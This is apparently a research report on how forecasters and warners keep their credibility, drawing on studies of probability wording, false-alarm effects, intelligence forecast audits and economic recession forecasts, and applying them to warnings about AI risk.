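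Their next experiment, with 243 people and a flood or a forest fire, also tested a range of 10–30%. The range protected trust in the expert as well as the single figure did, and both protected it better than "unlikely". In a final experiment with 246 people, a narrower range of 15–25% made no significant difference either. A range would avoid the false precision that worries British intelligence analysts, and these results suggest that experts who gave one would lose no more trust after a wrong forecast than if they had given a single number.

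The benefit was modest, though. In the volcano experiment, the format explained about 8% of the variation in how much credibility the expert lost. It did not affect whether participants would evacuate the city next time, and in the later experiments it had no overall effect on what people would pay for insurance. Someone can think less of an expert and still take the same precautions, particularly after seeing the disaster happen.

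An alarm-style warning usually fails in the opposite way, by describing a harm that does not occur. Collins and Mandel tested more combinations of forecast and outcome in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a company's stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had a low or high percentage chance of doing so. They imagined following the forecast by buying the stock or leaving it alone, and then learned what happened.

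When the adviser gave a low probability of the stock rising and it rose anyway, numbers preserved more credibility than words, as in the volcano experiment. When the stock fell, "unlikely" earned more credibility than "about a 20% chance". For high probabilities, the format made no difference, whether or not the stock rose. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper, also found that numbers helped after a miss only when the forecast had given a low probability. On this evidence, writing "70%" instead of "likely" does not help someone who warns of a disaster keep credibility if it doesn't happen.

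The reversal could matter for warnings about AI. If an adviser gives a stock a 20% chance of rising and it falls, the forecast was good, with a Brier score of 0.04. But that wording draws attention to the rise and may sound like a hint to buy, whereas "unlikely" clearly sounds like advice not to. Similarly, if someone gives an AI disaster a 20% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast scores well, but the audience may remember a false alarm. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were thinking about profits, not a catastrophe.

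Collins and Mandel also asked participants how clearly each forecast seemed to recommend buying or not buying. The advisers never made recommendations, so participants inferred them from the forecasts. Advisers gained credibility when a clear implied recommendation turned out well and lost it when one turned out badly. The correlation between credibility and this combination of clarity and outcome was 0.60. After allowing for that combination, the forecast's numerical error had almost no correlation with credibility (0.04 when the adviser used numbers and −0.03 when the adviser used words).

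As a remedy, they propose keeping forecasts and advice separate, with numbers for the forecast and a reasoned argument for the advice. Someone warning about AI could give a 5% chance of a certain harm by 2030, then argue separately that a cheap precaution is worthwhile at that probability. Nobody could then fairly call the forecast wrong just because the precaution proved unnecessary. But busy readers might not remember the distinction five years later.

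### False alarms in the laboratory and in tornado country

One bad outcome may not matter much for a warner with a long record, but false alarms can accumulate. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage a town's roads over 60 simulated winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid recommended salting at a different chance of freezing for different groups. Half of the groups also saw the forecast chance of freezing. The results below cover 354 students, including a control group that got no advice.

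| Aid recommends salt at | False alarms among its recommendations | Trust (1–6) | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.33 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.63 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.74 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.76 | $1,042 | $997 |

(The costs are expected costs, so they reflect the quality of the decisions and not luck with the weather.)

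Students whose aid recommended salt at a 10% probability had nine more false alarms than those whose aid used the correct threshold of 20%. They also trusted the aid less and made worse decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the effect as moderate. Roulston and Smith had suggested issuing fewer warnings, but among students who saw only the advice, a 30% threshold did not do significantly better than 20%. Showing the probability helped much more than raising the threshold. At the 20% threshold, it cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991, and students followed the advice more often.

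*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, based on a similar game, reports that giving probabilities persuaded more people to take the precaution than a flat recommendation did. A flat recommendation sounds certain, so each false alarm damages its credibility more. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation, without stating them, helped little. For AI warnings, this favours stating the probability over explaining at length why the reader should trust the advice.

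The false alarm rates in the salting experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%. Well-founded warnings about a 5% danger would be false alarms about 95% of the time, and the experiment can't show whether trust would survive that rate. Tornado warnings in the United States are a closer comparison, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and people respond to them with their lives at stake.

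Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Longer notice before a tornado and fewer false alarms had effects of about the same size, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse.

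Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real event whether they had acted on warnings, something casualty figures do not show. They estimated that where a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18% lower. But after allowing for other factors, the county's rate did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although over half the warnings were false in most of the areas. It's hard to see how people could lose faith over false alarms they had not noticed. Perhaps they reacted without keeping count, or perhaps those counties differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

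A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The average false alarm rate in these residents' counties was about 87%, and for nearly a third of residents every tornado warning had been false. This is encouraging for anyone who has to warn of rare dangers, although it relies on what people remembered doing. The real-world effect of false alarms is probably somewhere between zero and the substantial increase in deaths that Simmons and Sutter found. None of these studies suggests that people stop responding to warnings altogether.

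They may do so when alarms are few, memorable and clearly the result of a fault. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a dam's alarm system has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reported that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". This is only one town's experience, but it fits a distinction that Trainor and colleagues found in how the public defines false alarms. About 41% of their respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody had good reason to give. People who publish their evidence when they issue a warning make it easier for others to tell the two kinds apart later.

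### From volunteers to ministers

We can learn little from most of these experiments about how ministers treat people who warn them about AI. The volunteers judged a fictional expert with no history, no rivals and nothing to gain. A minister may know that the person giving a warning runs an AI company or belongs to the other party. Ministers also read summaries by staff, who can leave out a probability or explain it properly. Students in the salting game saw 60 results in one session, whereas a minister may wait three years to find out whether an AI warning was right, and may have changed jobs by then. Ministers also risk public blame if they ignore a correct warning, so it can be sensible for them to heed someone they don't trust.

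The experiments with national security professionals used more typical participants, but the decisions were still hypothetical. Research on AI warnings has mostly measured the public's first reaction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms such as discrimination, which still concerned them more. The participants did not see a warning fail, so the experiments cannot show whether a missed date would make them less worried about the next warning.

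### Predictions of climate catastrophe that have expired

Predictions of disaster by a specific date have a longer history in climate change than in AI. *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) collects 79 such predictions by public figures, 48 of which had passed their dates by the end of 2020. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), which analyzes them, argues that repeated failures make people less willing to believe the next forecast. It also found that predictions that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. Someone who searches the web for predictions will therefore tend to find those that don't mention uncertainty.

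The list shows what the public is likely to come across, but not how often climate warnings fail, because Rode and Fischbeck compiled it from online sources, where famous failures are easy to find. The link between uncertainty and a small online presence may also be due to fame. Politicians and celebrities are better known than most scientists, so their predictions might spread further even if they hedged. The loss of credibility is an inference from the failed predictions, since the data cover forecasts and web pages, not readers' trust.

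Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. Survivors would therefore see a perfect record of failure however high the risk had been. This excuse applies only to the most extreme AI warnings, because many people would survive a cyber attack or mass unemployment and could credit whoever predicted it.

Even without that complication, the 48 failed predictions are much stronger evidence against high probabilities than against low ones. If the disasters were independent and each had a 1% chance, there would be about a 62% chance that none of them would happen. At 10% each, that chance would be less than 1%. The failures are therefore only weak evidence against a scientist who gave a disaster a 1% chance, but that scientist may lose credibility along with the others if the public remembers only that the experts were wrong.

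Rode and Fischbeck advise making smaller predictions over shorter periods, so that people can check them before deciding whether to believe the big ones. They want regular forecasts of many climate variables, with experts' estimates of the uncertainty. Monthly surveys such as LEAP do something similar for AI. Accurate forecasts of next year's benchmark scores would not prove that a forecaster is right about a catastrophe in 2035, which may depend on quite different things. But badly wrong forecasts would give policymakers a reason to doubt the forecaster while they still have time to consult someone else.

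## How accurate security and intelligence forecasts have been

Intelligence agencies have warned governments about wars, coups and weapons programmes for decades, but their analysts rarely state numerical probabilities, and the agencies seldom go back to check how often they were right. One Canadian office did both, and its files are about as close as anyone has come to the complete list of forecasts needed to calculate a fair hit rate.

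### Six years of Canadian forecasts

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials across the government. He gave analysts a standard set of probability words and had them record a number for each, so that "very unlikely" meant one chance in ten and "almost certain" meant nine in ten. The numbers stayed in internal drafts, and the finished reports used only the words. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, offered to do the statistics. He recalls in Policy Options that Barnes was already tracking outcomes when they met.

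Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, started with all 3,881 judgements in a set of the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011. A quarter of these explained past or current events and 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which left 2,315 plain forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had numerical probabilities, while the rest used words such as "could" or "might" that the division considered too vague to translate into numbers. Two specialists from outside the division judged the outcomes. They could give a clear yes or no for 1,562 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 that both checked. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 more, including 30 that teams had written, and scored the remaining 1,514.

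The forecasts were very good. About 94% fell on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074, where lower is better. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.24. The analysts' probabilities accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, so they also distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. Senior analysts did so better than junior ones.

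Calibration was good but imperfect. The forecasts were mostly underconfident, with stated probabilities on average about eight percentage points too close to 50%. The median gap was seven points for the forecasts that mattered more to policymakers and four for the less important ones. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to caution, because analysts have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical officials, and mistakes are most serious on important topics. A minister who assumed that official analysts exaggerate, and so discounted each "likely", would have made this division's forecasts less accurate. The best-fitting correction made the probabilities more extreme, turning a stated 75% into about 92%. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to audit their own forecasts before applying it.

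In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) then examined 3,622 forecasts. This time they translated the analysts' words into numbers themselves, which they could do for 2,013 of the forecasts. The analysts again showed very good calibration and discrimination but were underconfident.

### Missing forecasts and easy questions

Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many forecasts, which could have made the record look better than it was. In the first audit, they tested this by treating every "could" and "might" as 50%, which raised the Brier score only to 0.097. Giving partial marks to the forecasts with unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090. In the second audit, 44% of the forecasts were uncodable, but the record was still far better than guesswork when all of them were treated as 50%. Vague wording therefore didn't hide a bad record, although readers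 learned little from nearly half the forecasts in the second audit.

Nobody scored the conditional forecasts, which numbered about 580 in the first audit. Many AI warnings are conditional, including Amodei's warning to the Senate about biology, so the Canadian record is a poor guide to their reliability. Barnes had also run the division whose work he was scoring, although outsiders judged the outcomes.

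*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) raises a more serious objection, which is that good scores may reflect easy questions. It is easier to score well forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly changes, than in St Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated 55% of them "harder", but only after the outcomes were known, and Tetlock and Mellers question what they were being compared with. A forecast that China and Japan will not clash at sea this year may look easy afterwards, even if one nervous junior officer could have started a fight.

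Easy questions don't fully explain the good results. Discarding every forecast that scored 0 or 0.01 removes only the analysts' successes, yet the rest still average roughly 0.15, well below the 0.25 baseline. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether easy topics had produced the good results in the second audit. If so, near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best, but they discriminated less well than the others. The "key judgements" at the front of reports, which analysts can't fill with trivia, were as accurate as the rest.

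A forecaster can have a good average score and still get the most important forecast wrong. Tetlock and Mellers remark that nobody will applaud a forecaster who was wrong only once if that mistake was about World War III. If an analyst makes 1,000 forecasts and gives a 5% chance to a war that then breaks out, the miss adds only 0.0009 to the analyst's average Brier score.

### Experts and officials who did much worse

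Tetlock's own long study of political experts had led people to expect much less accurate forecasts. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. The experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than simple statistical models. Forecasts by the best group of experts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, against 76% for the Canadian analysts.

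The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain the world through one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, and specialist knowledge gave no overall advantage. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialism, where they knew enough to argue persuasively for almost anything their theory implied. Hedgehogs also make more engaging television guests, which is consistent with the poor record of the best-known experts.

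Officials can be badly overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 probability estimates by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four defence colleges. They came from more than forty countries, mostly NATO members and partners, and nearly everyone asked took part. Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

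When the officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, it was true 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, so they had useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. Almost all of them (96%) would have scored better by making every answer less certain. Using words instead of numbers didn't help, since statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

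Officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. An alarm-style scenario presents an official with one claim, that a particular disaster will happen, and on this evidence the official will probably rate its likelihood somewhat too high. Asking about the alternatives as well should help.

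### Why the records differ

Part of the difference comes from how far ahead people were forecasting. Tetlock's experts often forecast five years or more ahead, whereas 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. Tetlock and Mellers led the group that won a large forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Over similarly short periods, the group's best teams had Brier scores close to the Canadian ones. But time horizons can't explain Friedman's results, because most of the questions in his study were about the present.

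Review and accountability are more promising explanations. A Canadian analyst drafted a forecast, consulted colleagues and other officials, and had to satisfy a manager, who would remember if it went wrong. Tetlock's experts were anonymous. Friedman's officials were answering a survey, probably with much less effort than they would give a real decision, and Friedman treats their answers as a measure of intuition. Officials who spent only two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants did better, scoring 0.274 against 0.291 for those who did not, but that was still worse than answering 50% every time.

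The Canadian analysts also wrote their own forecasts, about a region they studied full time. They could say "almost certain" where they knew a lot and "could" where they did not. Friedman's officials had to put a probability on every statement, whatever its subject. The Canadians' scores therefore partly reflect their skill in choosing what to forecast. That skill is useful, but it won't always help a minister who needs an answer to a particular question.

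No researcher has tested the same people on both tasks, so nobody knows how much each difference between them affects accuracy. Among AI warnings, the British cyber assessments resemble the Canadian forecasts in that they come from analysts working to common standards, but they look about two years ahead, further than nearly all the Canadian forecasts. When a company head or campaigner has a strong theory about AI, picks a date five years away and answers to no reviewer, the conditions are much more like those in which Tetlock's experts did worst.

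### American reports and a prediction market

Reviewed forecasts can still be inaccurate, judging by one test of American intelligence reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each giving the consensus of expert analysts from several agencies. The reports rarely contained numbers, so five experienced analysts who hadn't written them read them and estimated the probability that each report implied for a specific event, such as a clash between two militias with at least 100 deaths by a certain date. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with prices on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where staff bet points on the same questions.

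The market was more accurate than the reports, with an average error of 30 percentage points against 42. The reports also overestimated how likely events were. When readers took a report to imply a probability of around 70%, the event happened in 8 of 24 cases. When they took it to imply around 50%, the event happened in 2 of 22. The market overestimated too, as only 4 of the 15 events it put at around 70% happened.

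Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the comparison. The five readers had given their own forecasts before opening each report, and Mandel suspected that these had influenced how they interpreted it. The readers' own forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, close to the market's 0.188, while their interpretations of the reports scored worse, at 0.252. If analysts working alone could match the market, there was little sign that its advantage over the reports came from the wisdom of crowds. Mandel argued that readers had struggled with the odd task of extracting a number from a long document, and that their errors had been wrongly attributed to the reports.

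Lehner and Stastny replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (2019) that two forecasts of the same events will naturally resemble each other. Anyone's forecast of Toronto's monthly temperatures will resemble the one on a weather website, because both show warm summers. To allow for this, they correlated each reader's interpretations with other readers' personal forecasts and found a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own forecasts. From the difference, they estimated that personal bias explained roughly 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They added that they had set out to measure how readers understood the reports, regardless of what the writers had meant.

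Their reply addresses most of the charge of bias, but not the readers' success in matching the market. Neither side compared the forecasts with a simple baseline. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, so somebody who answered 18% to every question would have scored about 0.15 and beaten the market. Nobody knew that figure beforehand, but a forecaster who remembered that most dramatic events don't happen could have gained part of that advantage.

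The most worrying result for policymakers may be how much the readers disagreed. On 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. Still, in 37 cases a reader moved their own estimate away from the report's forecast after reading it, and in 32 of those the change improved the estimate. Apparently a report's analysis can help a reader even when its forecast is wrong.

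### Nuclear warnings that got better

American analysts have also overpredicted danger from the spread of a powerful new technology, a subject closer to AI. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked 199 US judgements from 1957 to 1966 about which countries wanted nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% were correct, but early judgements that a country would seek the bomb were much less accurate. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that only 14 of 32 such judgements were right in 1957–58, compared with 43 of 51 from 1960 to 1966. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each.

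Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. New spy satellites are a weaker explanation, because they mostly photographed other countries and couldn't show what governments intended. President Kennedy made the subject a higher priority, but only after accuracy had improved. Miller's explanation is plausible, although a ten-year forecast from 1957 still had seven years left in 1960, so the lessons probably came from shorter forecasts and from judgements about what governments wanted at the time.

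The estimates normally looked ten years ahead. After allowing for other factors, judgements with a narrower time frame were about 34 percentage points less likely to be correct, but they were also more useful, since a government can do more with a forecast of "within three years" than "within ten". About 21% of all the judgements were too vague to test. This share did not rise as accuracy improved, so the analysts had not become more accurate simply by making vaguer judgements.

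The share of forecasts judged correct also depends on who is counting and what they count. A writer in Good Authority calculates that British and American estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European agencies were right only about half the time.

### How much accuracy vague words lose

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade their country and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written advice gave the plan "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the phrase, thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The Bay of Pigs invasion failed. A forecast of 30% would have scored a respectable 0.09, but if Kennedy took the phrase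 to mean 60%, the forecast he received scored 0.36.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are expressed in vague terms instead of numbers. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from the tournament that Tetlock and Mellers's team won, rounded each one to the middle of the range that an official expression would cover, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. They did this for the seven terms that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use, seven equal ranges, three levels of confidence, and the two categories implied by verbs such as "we judge", which indicate only whether a claim is more likely true than false.

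| Rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters | Median loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official terms | 0.7% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two categories ("we judge") | 31.4% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters' huge losses from rounding look worse than they are because their scores start so close to zero. If someone gives 99% to an event that happens, the score is 0.0001, where 0 is perfect. Rounding the forecast to 93%, the middle of the top seventh of the scale, raises the score to about 0.005, fifty times worse but still excellent. Rounding to 75%, as the phrase "we judge" would require, raises it to 0.06, a loss that a decision-maker might notice.

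Using the seven official terms barely reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy. This supports agencies that prefer words, provided readers know exactly what range each word covers. Many don't, as the experiments on "unlikely" showed. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that the Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate when readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. The tournament forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so fine distinctions may be worth less in a forecast about AI in 2035.

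The larger losses come from using confidence levels or verbs instead of probabilities, which agencies do even when they have official probability terms. In January 2017, US agencies reported on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The report explained the official terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or only that the evidence was weaker.

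### Iraq in 2002

The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is the best-known example of confidence in a wrong judgement. Its declassified key judgements stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and colleagues quote two of the supporting claims, both made without a probability. The first, introduced with "we assess", was that Iraq had renewed production of mustard gas and nerve agents. The second, introduced with "we judge", was that "all key aspects" of an offensive biological weapons programme were active. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active programmes to make such weapons.

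One well-known failure isn't enough to estimate how often high-confidence judgements are wrong. The wrong claims about Iraq shouldn't be counted as separate failures, because they shared the assumption that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. If one was wrong, the others probably were too.

Analysts concluded that aluminium tubes imported by Iraq were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, despite evidence that they were for ordinary rockets. The rocket explanation turned out to be correct. Friedman suggests that asking how likely Iraq was to be building nuclear weapons may have encouraged analysts to favour the centrifuge explanation, much as the officials in the survey favoured whichever claim they saw. Estimating the chances of centrifuges, rockets and other uses side by side might have helped. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), drawing on nearly 400 declassified US estimates, argue that analysts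 too often use methods meant to eliminate uncertainty rather than assess it.

The reaction to a famous failure can also distort later warnings. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use the term "accountability ping-pong" for how critics blame agencies for missing a threat and then for raising a false alarm. US agencies wrote the Iraq estimate a year after they failed to prevent the September 2001 attacks. An agency under this pressure can easily change how readily it warns without getting better at telling real threats from imaginary ones. It will then miss fewer threats but raise more false alarms, or the reverse, depending on which mistake it made last.

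## How accurate economic forecasts and crisis warnings have been

Governments publish growth and unemployment figures several times a year, so economic forecasters find out whether they were right much more often than intelligence analysts do. Economists hardly ever predict a recession a year ahead, so they raise few false alarms but miss most recessions.

### The recessions nobody predicted

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions*, checked growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They used averages of private forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics, and official forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They counted a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or about 12%. A forecast of growth below zero counted as predicting a recession.

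| Date of forecast | Private: recessions predicted (of 153) | Private: false alarms | IMF: recessions predicted (of 153) | IMF: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | 81 | 24 |
| October, same year | 118 | 33 | 113 | 27 |

In April of the year before a recession, forecasters expected growth of about 3% on average. The five recessions that private forecasters predicted that early all came in 2008 or later. Treating each of their April forecasts as a yes-or-no prediction of recession gives a Brier score of 0.119, where lower is better. Someone who never predicted a recession would have scored 0.117, and someone who gave every country a 12% chance every year would have scored 0.103.

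This comparison is a little unfair, because the forecasters published a single figure for growth, not a probability of recession. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will normally still forecast positive growth. If the evidence a year ahead seldom raises the probability above 50%, even excellent forecasters will miss nearly every recession by this measure. But a minister deciding whether to take a cheap precaution needs to know about the 30% chance, which the growth figure doesn't show.

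The misses were also not independent, because 40 of the 153 recessions happened in 2009, when a single financial crisis hit most of the countries in the sample. Still, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported an even worse record in a wider tally by an economist named Brigden, which includes economies as small as Nauru. The IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of the downturns in that tally even in the spring of the year they occurred, compared with just over half in the sample of 63 countries.

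### Why forecasters are slow to raise the alarm

An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may miss recessions because they lack the information to see them coming, are slow to accept bad news, or fear for their reputations. An economist who wrongly predicts a recession stands out more than one who fails to predict a real one, because many others have usually missed it too.

Forecasters were no better at predicting booms than recessions, so fear of raising false alarms cannot fully explain their misses. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts of that year's growth were about 1.5 percentage points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that the main problem is a lack of information. Many economic models also assume that growth soon returns to normal, so they rarely produce large swings in either direction.

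Forecasters also appear to absorb news slowly. A forecaster who made full use of new information would be as likely to raise the next forecast as to lower it. But when private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. The IMF's further cut averaged 0.21 points. This pattern largely disappeared in recession years because forecasters made big revisions quickly once the trouble was obvious, but by then it was too late to give much warning.

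The private and IMF forecasts were nearly identical, and their errors had a correlation of more than 0.9. Political pressure on the IMF therefore can't be the main reason for the missed recessions, unless private forecasters were copying the IMF's forecasts.

### The IMF before the 2008 crisis

Institutional pressures may matter more when an organisation decides which dangers to emphasise. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined what the IMF told governments from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators found that the IMF had mostly reassured people rather than warning them about the weaknesses that led to the crisis. They did not blame it for failing to predict the date or size of the crisis. In April 2007 the IMF said that global economic risks had declined since September 2006. It had also praised the light regulation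 of American finance and recommended the American and British approach to other countries.

Some people inside the IMF saw the danger. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, its chief economist, warned that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks and cause a full-blown liquidity crisis. He described such a downturn as unlikely but very damaging. Nobody followed up on the warning. When the evaluators asked why, the most common answer was that staff had thought the danger improbable. Rajan's honesty about the odds seems to have made his warning easier to ignore.

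Before the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF warned repeatedly that the large American trade deficit could lead to a disorderly fall in the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, which senior officials in some rich countries called alarmist. By that summer the IMF was publicly expressing more confidence that the crisis had been contained, but the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September.

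Staff told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office that they had strong incentives to agree with the prevailing view. Several senior staff felt that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody was punished for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. Teams were more comfortable criticising small countries than the IMF's largest shareholders. Some rich countries' governments pressed staff to tone down their criticisms, but the evaluators concluded that political constraints, apart perhaps from self-censorship, had not been a major factor. They put more weight on groupthink among economists who believed that markets would discipline banks. Staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, so a shortage of data was not a core reason either.

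The evaluators acknowledged that they had the advantage of hindsight. IMF reports had listed many risks, and it was much easier to pick out the important ones in 2011 than in 2005. In their reply, IMF staff said they wanted new work on risks to lead to frank discussion, "at least in private" when public candour was impossible (IMF, 2011). Some discretion is justified because a public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it. But outsiders cannot score private warnings, so the institution will look more complacent in its public record than it was in its advice.

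Too much optimism may also do harm. Beaudry and Willems (2018) found in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* that recessions and fiscal problems were more likely in countries where past growth expectations had been too high. They used variations in the optimism of IMF forecasts to try to test whether over-optimism was a cause. If they are right, forecasters who hold back bad news to protect their reputations may make a recession more likely.

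### Early-warning models and the price of catching more crises

An early-warning model combines indicators such as credit growth and house prices into a measure of risk, and signals an alarm when the measure passes a threshold. A forecaster's career concerns do not affect the calculation, but people still choose the threshold and which countries to include. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF set up a regular screening of countries called the Vulnerability Exercise. It left out the advanced economies, where the next global crisis began, even though some IMF board members had asked for them to be included.

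Lowering the threshold catches more crises but produces more false alarms, which can far outnumber the correct ones when crises are rare. A hypothetical model that catches 80% of recessions and gives a false alarm in 20% of other years would catch about 122 of the 153 recessions in the sample of 63 countries. It would also give about 231 false alarms, so only 35% of its alarms would be right. If the model had the same detection and false-alarm rates for a crisis that happens once in fifty years, only about 8% of its alarms would be right.

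Human forecasters gave few false alarms a year ahead but missed nearly every recession, as if they had set a very high threshold for predicting one. They did far better by October of the recession year, but a government would then have had less than three months of the year left to respond.

### How sure economists are

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists estimate the probability that inflation, for example, will fall within various ranges. Campbell and Moore, two researchers at the Haas business school in Berkeley, compared these probabilities with the outcomes. Gaskell reports in a blog post that the forecasters were 53% confident in their predictions on average but were right only 23% of the time.

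The forecasters were overconfident, claiming to be right more than twice as often as the 23% they achieved. A 23% hit rate is not necessarily bad in itself, because a narrow range is hard to hit. If every prediction had carried exactly 53% confidence, the average Brier score would have been about 0.27, a little worse than answering 50% every time. Stating 23% confidence in the same predictions would have improved the score to about 0.18.

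Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence overprecision, which means being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know their knowledge is incomplete but don't know how to allow for this when they assign probabilities. For instance, they may picture a sensible spread of outcomes around their best guess but forget that the spread could be centred on the wrong value.

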